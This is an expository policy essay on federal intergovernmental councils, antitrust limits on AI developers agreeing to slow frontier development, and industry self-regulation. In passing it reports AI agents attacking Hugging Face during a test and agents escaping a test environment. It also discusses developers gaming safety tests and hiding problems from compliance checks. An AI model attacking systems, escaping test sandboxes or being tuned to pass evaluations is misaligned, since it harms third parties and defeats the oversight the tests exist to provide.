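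According to *Public Health Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic in Australia*, critics had called the country's coordination bodies slow and bureaucratic even before the pandemic. In early March 2020, states began responding to the virus on their own. On 13 March the prime minister created the National Cabinet, in which every state and territory leader has an equal place, according to *What Can Be Learned from the Early Stages of the COVID-19 Vaccination*. The prime minister still chaired it, and it met far more often than the Council of Australian Governments, which it permanently replaced that May.

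In September 2020, Australia's National Cabinet tried to agree on a definition of a virus hotspot so that states could reopen their borders to people from outside those areas. Western Australia refused. The prime minister then dropped the expectation of unanimity, and the other seven leaders went ahead. Western Australia kept its border closed for the time being, since the others' decisions could not bind it.

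### Interstate compacts in the United States

Compacts bind their members much more firmly because courts can enforce them and a member can't change the terms alone. *Formal agreement between two or more states* counts more than 250 active compacts and estimates that the average state belongs to about 25. These compacts cover boundaries, natural resources, disasters and the needs of military families who move between states.

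The strength of interstate compacts makes them hard to negotiate and harder to change. In 1922, seven states negotiated a compact on the Colorado River, with Herbert Hoover, the federal representative, as chair. They couldn't agree on a share for each state, so they divided the water between two groups of states, an upper and a lower basin. Arizona refused to ratify until 1944, and the compact took effect in 1929 only because Congress allowed it to start with six members.

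The compact's negotiators relied on records from unusually wet years, so they promised more water than the river normally carries. The states have argued about how to share the shortage ever since. Rewriting the compact would need the consent of all seven states, including those that benefit from the old terms.

American states also have councils, such as the National Governors Association, which lobbies Congress for them. Behnke and Mueller describe it as most effective when all the states want the same thing, which polarisation has made rarer.

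State cooperation on AI looks more like these associations than like a compact, since neither of the two groups described here can bind a state. In May 2025 a group of legislators from several states was seeking Republican support against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (Privacy Daily, *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium*, 2025). Later that year MeriTalk SLG, a news site about state and local government, reported on a task force of state attorneys general that hopes to prevent abuses of AI.

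*A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review in January 2026, calls for strong federal standards that preserve state authority. It concerns preemption and uses "compact" loosely, without proposing an agreement between states.

### Why some federations build stronger councils

Nicole Bolleyer's *Intergovernmental Cooperation* (2009) seeks to explain how governments cooperate by examining how each one is organized internally. She compared Canada, Switzerland and the United States, then applied the argument to the European Union. Her main finding was that governments that share power internally build lasting institutions with other governments, while those that concentrate power avoid them.

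A party that governs alone gives up more freedom by committing itself to a council than a coalition does, because a coalition already has to compromise at home. The single party also has more to lose at the next election, since defeat removes it from office entirely. It therefore has a stronger reason to blame other governments when something goes wrong, which is harder to do if it has recently signed a joint policy with them.

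This fits Switzerland, where several parties share power in each canton, and Canada, where single parties usually govern. In the United States, governors and legislatures share power but often oppose each other. They have separate national associations, neither of which can represent a whole state.

Australia fits this pattern less well. Its governments are mostly run by one party or a stable alliance, yet COAG met regularly and had many committees. A federal government with money can apparently set up an elaborate council even when its partners are unwilling, although it will probably keep control of the council. Size may matter too. Behnke and Mueller suggest that Canada's provinces and Australia's states rely less on councils because they are fewer and larger. There are too few federations to separate these explanations cleanly.

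### Which councils escape federal domination

In *Managing Interdependencies in Federal Systems* (2020), Johanna Schnabel asked when councils lead to solutions that all governments help design, adopt and then comply with, rather than ones that a single government imposes. She compared Australia, Canada, Germany and Switzerland by tracing who developed, adopted and carried out major reforms of fiscal policy and education.

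She concluded that a council must take on contentious problems, meet regularly with proper staff and procedures, be free of federal domination, and work within a political system that encourages compromise. The four fiscal reforms show how these conditions work.

| Reform | Established routines and staff | Federal government dominates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German debt brake | Yes | No | Joint design, nearly all states complied |
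| Swiss corporate tax reform | Yes | No | Joint design, but voters rejected it |
| Australian grants reform | Yes | Yes | Mostly federal design with state input, later federal breaches |
| Canadian social union | No | Yes | Federal design, later federal breaches |

Comparing the last two rows suggests that committees and regular meetings help even when the federal government is in charge, because the states can at least change the drafts. But comparing Australia with Germany suggests that these routines can't make up for federal domination.

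The second comparison is less secure because the countries differ in more than their councils. The German states could have vetoed the debt brake in the Bundesrat. The Swiss constitution requires the federal government to consult the cantons on laws that affect them, and it did so during the tax reform even though the federal finance minister chaired the meetings. The Australian and Canadian federal governments have almost unlimited freedom to spend. A federal government may dominate a council because it is already powerful. If so, giving the chair to someone else would change little.

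Schnabel (2023), in *Managing Intergovernmental Relations in Federal Systems*, nevertheless recommends a rotating chair, an independent secretariat and frequent meetings. She also recommends councils that exclude the federal government, so that the states can agree among themselves first. These changes are cheap and seem worth making. They would probably be most useful where the federal government already needs the states to consent to a policy or help carry it out.

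Her measure of success is also narrower than it may appear. It covers whether governments kept their autonomy and honored their commitments, and a council could achieve both while adopting a bad policy.

### COVID-19 as a test under time pressure

The pandemic forced many federations to coordinate within days. Kleider and Toubeau (2026), in *What Determines the Responses of Multi-Level States to Crises?*, studied 13 countries over four periods of 2020 and sorted their responses into coordination, central control, and regions acting on their own.

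The study scored each country from 0 to 1 on how much it coordinated and on how fully it had certain features, such as institutions that give regions a say in national decisions. It then tested whether any feature was necessary for coordination. A test result of 1 would mean that no country's coordination score exceeded its score for the feature, and researchers usually accept 0.9 as enough to call a feature necessary.

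Kleider and Toubeau's numbers don't fully support their conclusion that coordination in a crisis can't happen without institutions for sharing decisions. When they compared coordination with central control, these institutions scored 0.904 from March onwards, only just enough to count as necessary, and 0.873 for the whole year. When they compared coordination with regions acting alone, the score from March onwards was 0.842.

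The result for party politics is firmer. Disagreement between the parties in national and regional government over how to handle the virus scored 0.94 as a necessary condition for regions going their own way. This happened in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Lecours, Béland and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Intergovernmental Conflict in the COVID-19 Crisis*, likewise found more conflict between governments in the United States than in Canada or Australia, and linked this partly to the American presidential system, which gave a populist outsider an opening.

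Schnabel and Hegele (2021), in *Explaining Intergovernmental Coordination during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, studied four federations that all had councils and found that stronger councils didn't bring closer coordination. Coordination depended more on whether the two levels of government shared legal responsibility, how severe the problem was, and whether the measure distributed resources. The two studies are compatible if governments need some way to decide together but gain little in an emergency from improving it further.

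Germany and Switzerland both had strong councils but used them very differently. In *Crisis management in federal states*, Schnabel, Freiburghaus and Hegele (2022) examined more than 900 resolutions and press releases from 2019 and 2020. In Germany, the share of the premiers' resolutions that committed governments to specific measures rose from 13.8% to 58.1%. The premiers sometimes met the chancellor as often as weekly, and the federal government mostly coordinated and mediated, although it had the legal power to do more.

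In Switzerland, the federal government took most decisions itself from mid-March to mid-June 2020. The Conference of Cantonal Governments published only eight documents that year, down from 16, and only three concerned the coronavirus. It had agreed to let the cantons' health ministers deal with the federal government instead. Schnabel and colleagues attribute the difference from Germany to how state and cantonal governments work internally. A German premier ranks above the state's ministers and can commit all of them, while members of a Swiss cantonal government are equals.

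The German success didn't last. In March 2021, after the study period, the premiers and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed overnight on an Easter shutdown that proved unworkable, and she withdrew it about a day later with an apology. The states had coordinated well for a year, but the federal government thought they were no longer keeping their promises and took over. In April the federal parliament passed a law that imposed restrictions automatically wherever infections were high.

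The effect of coordination on results is also uncertain. Guderjan, Koelling and Schnabel found no clear difference in effectiveness or accountability between strongly coordinated and uncoordinated economic and social measures. In decentralised countries, though, weak coordination was associated with less successful responses. That may mean that coordination helps most where power is most divided, or that badly run countries are worse at both coordinating and responding.

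### Objections to government by council

Councils shift power from legislatures to executives. Ministers negotiate in private and come home with a finished agreement, which their parliament can reject only by upsetting every other government. Voters can't easily tell who insisted on what, so each minister can take credit for the popular parts and blame colleagues for the rest. The Australian government argued that the National Cabinet was a committee of its own cabinet, so it could keep its papers secret, but a tribunal rejected this in 2021.

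Switzerland makes ministers more accountable for the agreements they negotiate by letting the public vote. In 2017 voters rejected a corporate tax reform that the federal and cantonal governments had negotiated, and in 2019 they approved a revised version. But public votes delay agreements and give critics another chance to stop them.

Federal money can also make a negotiation more like an order. Suppose a province values its own policy at 10 and the federal government's preferred policy at 6. The federal government offers a grant of 5 to any province that adopts its policy, and funds the grant with taxes that the province's residents must pay whether or not the province accepts.

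| | Value of policy | Grant | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal programme | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Province refuses | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Province accepts | 6 | 5 | −5 | 6 |

The province accepts and ends up worse off than if it had received no offer. Its consent is formally voluntary, but the federal government has reduced what the province would get by refusing from 10 to 5. The Trump administration applied similar pressure when it threatened to withhold broadband money from states with AI laws it disliked.

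Such pressure can still be justified. If the province's own policy caused damage of more than 4 to its neighbours, the federal policy would be better for the country as a whole, and a council that fully protected the province's autonomy would allow the damage to continue. This is a serious problem with judging councils by how well they resist the federal government.

### When governments cooperated and when they competed

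Outside pressure helped in nearly all the successful cases. Germany had to deal with its debts after the financial crisis, the cantons knew that the federal government could take over school harmonisation, and in 2020 the virus threatened everyone. Federal governments also had reasons to treat the states as partners. Germany's needed their votes in the Bundesrat and their officials to carry out its laws. Where a federal government needed neither the states' consent nor much of their help, as in the Canadian social union talks with the provinces, it mostly got its way.

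Shared aims mattered at least as much as formal institutions. The German states were governed by different parties, but those parties agreed that the virus was dangerous. American governors and the president did not agree on that. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against each other for masks and ventilators.

Governments also kept competing when cooperation would have meant losing something to a neighbour. The Swiss cantons that harmonised their schools have competed for companies for decades. When the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, pressed Switzerland to abolish special low tax rates for some international companies, the cantons and the federal government worked out a joint reform that abolished them. Many cantons then kept competing for the companies by cutting their ordinary rates, and the federal government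 gave the cantons a larger share of its own tax revenue to help pay for this.

A canton loses nothing to its neighbours by adopting the common school starting age, but it may lose a company to them by raising its taxes. Common forms for reporting AI incidents and shared testing methods are more like the school starting age, and governments could probably agree on them in an ordinary council. Limits that slow a developer down are more like taxes, and the federal experience suggests that to agree on them a council would also need a credible threat of central action, or money to compensate the governments that host the developers.

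## Agreements between developers and competition law

Developers could agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for governments to settle on a rule. In the United States, such an agreement might violate competition (antitrust) law. Unlike safety regulators, the officials who enforce this law are responsible for making companies compete, and a promise to compete less hard on AI capabilities can look to them much like a promise to keep prices high.

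### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the prospect of AI automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing this research. The 1,171 names on its website include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

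The signatories didn't ask for a pause, and they wanted different things. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. His approach is legally riskier because the Supreme Court's protection of joint lobbying, which dates from 1961, lets competitors ask the government for a law that restricts them all but doesn't cover restrictions they agree on among themselves.

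On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He gave two reasons for acting now. AI was speeding up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn a lot from the failures of current models, which they couldn't from the much weaker models of 2023.

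The second step would be a pacing agreement, which limits how fast developers raise their models' capabilities. The law firm Holland & Knight lists the forms Amodei suggested, including limits on the computing power used in training or on the use of AI to improve AI. Developers could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue.

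Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Neither government was therefore willing to support the third step. The second step doesn't strictly need Trump's support, but the developers do need some assurance that they won't be punished for it.

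### What Anthropic did alone

A company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission. In a sequel to his essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that he would extend it if safety work fell short. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, though research on safety and security can go ahead in the meantime.

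Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider can check any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining starts, and the company decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The delay was also not news, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. But that disclosure also suggests that the delay is real, because investors can sue a company that lies in a prospectus.

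In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz raises the broader objection that Anthropic hopes to set an example for others to copy, but encourages them to race by racing towards superintelligence itself.

In the developers' game, a developer does worst when it alone is careful. Anthropic can delay for six weeks because it would lose only part of its lead. If it delayed for a year, it would probably lose the whole lead, so it would want its rivals to stop too.

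### What the Sherman Act forbids

Mutual racing looks like a failure in the developers' game, but the same incentives make price competition work as it is supposed to. Two shops would both earn more by keeping prices high, but they cut them because neither can trust the other, and their customers benefit. Antitrust law preserves this competition by forbidding companies from making agreements to stop competing.

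Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff must first show that an agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then argue that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with a less harmful agreement. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning the court condemns them without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices and, ordinarily, agreements to restrict output.

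Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court classified it as a plain restriction of output, the developers would lose without being allowed to argue that the pause made anyone safer.

Developers might also lose under the rule of reason, because of a 1978 case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law. Companies can therefore defend an agreement by showing that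 it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Amodei's case for pacing is very close to the argument the Court rejected.

Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from a developer. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not buy it, so the difference seems to be mainly scale.

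David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has a more promising argument. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so promote competition. He thinks they qualify as ancillary restraints, which are limits that a legitimate joint project needs to work. This argument fits the 1978 decision better because it defends the agreement in terms of competition. Suppose a pause costs users $5 billion in delayed improvements. On Lawrence's reasoning, it still increases output if it reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than half a percentage point. But a judge would have to estimate that reduction, and neither judges nor safety regulators can do that with any confidence.

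John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks developers have created a legal problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight likewise contrasts a joint promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable. This is sensible legal advice, but it removes the part of the agreement that would stop the race, because developers that set their own timetables still have the same reasons to hurry.

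### Four ways to pause together

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a detailed scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers are told and pause similar work. They investigate the danger, add precautions, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk differs a lot between the four versions of the scheme that the paper describes.

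| Version | What holds developers to the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | Commitments to each other | High, perhaps illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Intermediate |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low |

A developer that decides on its own to pause takes little legal risk, because a violation of Section 1 requires an agreement. But voluntary pauses are also the least likely to work. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asking developers to pause for six months. Felstead notes that no developer did, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

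A formal agreement could give them that confidence, but the features that make a pause credible also prove an agreement. Suppose A and B sign a contract to stop training whenever either's model fails a test. Inspectors can confirm that they have stopped, and a developer that breaks the contract pays $1 billion. Each can now trust the other much more. But a plaintiff could use the contract to prove that they agreed, the inspection reports to prove that they carried it out, and the $1 billion penalty to prove that neither was free to decide for itself.

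Felstead considers the shared auditor more defensible because it avoids direct promises between competitors. However, if B must stop when A's model fails, the arrangement still restricts B's output. Courts have sometimes found a conspiracy among companies that each dealt separately with the same partner, as with Apple and five book publishers over the price of e-books. The contracts would be safer if each developer paused only when its own model failed, but A would be less willing to sign if B could keep working while A was paused.

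A statute that requires every developer to pause in defined circumstances removes nearly all of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Passing one would take a majority in Congress, which no proposal for national AI rules has yet won.

### Who can sue

A federal promise not to challenge a pacing agreement wouldn't protect developers from all antitrust suits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue under federal and state antitrust laws. Private parties who win can collect three times their losses.

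State officials sometimes act after federal officials have finished. In 1988 the FTC approved a merger between two supermarket companies, with conditions. The next day California sued to stop it, and the Supreme Court later held that a court could order the merged company broken up.

There are 51 state attorneys general, counting the District of Columbia's. If each independently had a 2% chance of suing over a pacing agreement, the chance that at least one would sue is about 64%, before counting private plaintiffs. The same arithmetic that makes several regulators better than one at catching a developer that races also makes a lawsuit more likely when developers agree to stop racing. An agreement that moves both developers from racing to care raises each one's payoff by 1. If there is a one in four chance that someone sues and wins, the expected loss exceeds that gain when a judgment would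 cost a developer more than 4.

A single office can also have conflicting duties. California's Attorney General, who is suing OpenAI over its safeguards, also enforces a state law against agreements that restrict competition. He could in principle sue developers for moving too fast and then sue them for agreeing to slow down.

The first legal challenge came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, when four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their claim that a slowdown reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

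*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that the plaintiffs built from executives' public statements and press reports, without any leaked documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' endorsements as acceptance. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not dispute that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer warned that it could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements.

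The case looks hard to win on these facts. Endorsing an essay is very different from promising to train fewer models, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. But a weak case can still discourage cooperation. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver, and the plaintiffs cite this as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. A company's lawyers might conclude that even asking in public whether an agreement would be legal is dangerous. Felstead thinks the prospect of years of litigation deters safety work even if the developers would eventually win.

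### What the federal agencies have said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September, speaking for himself, that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

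Two days later Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* adds that the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI threats. Neither official announced an investigation in these remarks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

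In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance saying that companies could usually share technical information about cybersecurity threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* considers this guidance a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but warns that it doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development or release dates.

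In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them. They opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, told the agencies that collaboration in AI could promote competition, and Felstead reports that several other submissions asked for protection for safety work. In July the agencies were still revising the guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

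### Is a pacing agreement a cartel?

Many critics think developers are using safety to escape competition. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for building a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush newcomers, while large developers could afford it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies with shared commercial interests writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". On the left, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

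There is a sound economic argument for being wary of agreements between developers to delay new models. Suppose two developers would each spend $10 billion on new models just to keep their existing customers. If they agree to skip a generation, each saves $10 billion, while their customers pay the same price for older models. Both would want this agreement even if AI were perfectly safe, so their enthusiasm for it is little evidence that they are motivated by safety. One expert who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

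Enforcers could learn more from the details of the agreement. Developers that were serious about safety would put much of the money they saved by pausing into safety work, and would let someone else decide when the pause ended. They would also have no reason to discuss prices or customers.

It is harder to decide whether the agreement should cover newcomers. An agreement among only the leading developers lets challengers catch up, which a cartel would normally try to prevent. But the agreement may collapse for that reason, and it leaves the least careful developers free to race. Amodei therefore prefers regulation that covers every American frontier company, including unwilling ones. Such regulation would make pacing more effective, and Ferguson also suspects the companies of wanting it.

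Other critics think developers don't need an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines helping each other with safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the two federal agencies under President Biden, also saw no need for a waiver. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law gives developers more room than the argument over a waiver suggests.

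This is probably right for most safety work. If one developer warns the others that its agents have found a way out of a test environment, customers lose nothing. The argument is much less convincing for limits on training, which is the cooperation that would change the developers' game. Kanter himself defended only "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security", and said companies don't need to coordinate in order to make safe products. On that view, developers have no need to agree on pacing, so they don't need an exemption for it.

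### Ways to make a pause lawful

| Remedy | Who must act | Does it stop states and private parties from suing? | Could it cover limits on pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Justice Department and FTC | No | Possibly, but neither has offered this |
| Review of a specific plan | Justice Department or FTC | No | If the agency accepts the plan |
| Agency waiver | Justice Department and FTC | No | Only as a promise not to sue |
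| Statutory exemption | Congress | Yes, if it covers state law too | If Congress includes them |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Yes, in practice | Yes |

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. They suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Guidance is quick to issue and easy to correct. Courts might find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

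Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Neither the Justice Department nor the Federal Trade Commission has a general power to suspend the Sherman Act, so without legislation, a waiver would protect developers only from the agency that issued it. An informal understanding with the White House would offer no more protection. In 1940, oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court said that even tacit official approval would not have given them immunity.

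A statutory exemption could bind everyone. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal from developers. It would remove much of the legal doubt about sharing warnings and test results, but it wouldn't cover agreements on limits. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance in Washington even to limited protection for developing joint safety standards. The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses. It would help developers that study safety together, but it generally doesn't protect agreements to restrict the research that each does alone.

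A legal duty to pause is the best remedy for the specific problem of pacing. It covers developers that would refuse to join an agreement, and it lets officials rather than competitors decide when to stop. In the November essay, Amodei asked for something close to this, including a law to block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He also wants every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. A legal duty would still need thresholds that don't quickly go out of date.

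States might be able to protect agreements between developers from federal competition law without action by Congress. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't restrain state governments, and it upheld a Californian programme that restricted the supply of raisins, even though nearly all of them were sold outside the state. Private companies can share this immunity if a state has clearly chosen to replace competition with regulation and actively supervises what they do. California could therefore try to order or supervise a pause in AI development. Courts might object to one state controlling a national market, and Congress could override it. Divided authority still has an advantage here, because a state can permit cooperation that federal agencies would otherwise challenge.

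### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and a pacing agreement might count as a restriction "by object", which enforcers can condemn without proving its effects. But companies can always try to justify an agreement, which the American per se rule doesn't allow. They must show that it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A pacing agreement could easily fail the condition on consumers' share if most of the benefit went to people who don't use the product.

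Several European carmakers worked together legitimately on technology to clean exhaust fumes, but then agreed not to clean them better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion for that agreement. Developers that agreed on a common safety standard would therefore have to leave each other free to exceed it.

Britain's rules are similar, but ministers there, unlike American agencies, can exclude an agreement from the main prohibition for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They did this in March 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate to keep food on the shelves during the pandemic. A minister could make a similar order for AI developers, though it would protect them only from British law.

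## Self-regulation by groups of developers

Developers that agree on safety rules still need someone to check that everyone follows them. An industry can set up its own body to do this, and the leading AI developers began planning one in 2026. Nuclear power companies, chemical manufacturers and stockbrokers have all tried self-regulation, with very different results.

### How an industry body restrains its members

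The members of an industry body agree on standards, let the body check whether they comply, and punish members that don't. Punishments range from embarrassment in front of other executives to expulsion. Companies usually accept this because they expect the government to impose something worse if they do nothing, or because they think the public will blame all of them for one company's accident.

Expulsion deters a company only if membership is worth a lot. In the developers' game, a developer gains 1 by racing. If the body has a 30% chance of catching it, expulsion must reduce its payoff by more than 3.33 to make racing unprofitable, which is more than the 3 a developer gets when both are careful. A seat at an industry forum is worth far less than that, though the right to sell models in the United States might be worth enough.

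When all developers share the blame for one developer's accident, each has more reason to police the others than to restrain itself. Suppose racing by developer A adds a 10% chance of an accident that lowers every developer's payoff by 6. A gains 1 by racing and expects to lose only 0.6, so it still races. Developer B expects the same 0.6 loss from A's racing and also loses customers to A, so it has reason to stop A.

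The threat of regulation has a similar problem. Suppose five developers think there is a 60% chance of a law that would cost each of them 5. Serious self-regulation by all five would cut that chance to 20%, saving each developer an expected 2 at a cost of 1, so they would all gain. But if each developer contributes a fifth of the effect, it saves only 0.4 by taking part, so it would rather leave the work to the others. Developers also need only persuade legislators that self-regulation works, and they can relax their efforts once legislators lose interest.

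Even a body with willing members can fail at setting standards, checking compliance or punishing violations. Each member will favour tests that its own models already pass. During compliance checks, members may hide problems, especially in models they use only internally, and they won't want rivals to learn their methods. Punishment is awkward because executives have to penalise a company that may judge theirs next year, and an angry member can leave. Joint punishment can also carry antitrust risk.

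### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Developers already have one industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*), and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The non-profit identifies best practices, supports standards, promotes safety research, and helps its members and others share information.

The Frontier Model Forum has published reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities and write a safety framework. In 2023 it helped start a research fund of more than $10 million. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

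This work is useful, but it mostly covers the parts of cooperation that need little enforcement. A developer gives up very little by warning others about a new kind of attack. The Forum doesn't inspect its members or fine them, and a developer can race without joining. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* noted in July 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the Forum.

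### From a public-private regulator to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

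The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update them as AI improved. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, wherever the developer was based. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

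Hassabis paid some attention to how developers might game the tests. They would help design the first ones, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. His plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory testing is vaguer. He doesn't say who would decide that the tests were ready, and developers that disliked the results would have a reason to argue that they weren't. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a precise roadmap to a compulsory one, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*

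People who rarely agree supported the proposal. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Musk praised it. David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, also praised it because he preferred it to direct government control. It probably helped that a month earlier the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without warning.

The administration was already considering something similar. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. The SEC's power over such bodies comes from securities law, so compulsory testing of AI models would probably have needed an act of Congress.

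Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August. The order hadn't won enough support inside the administration.

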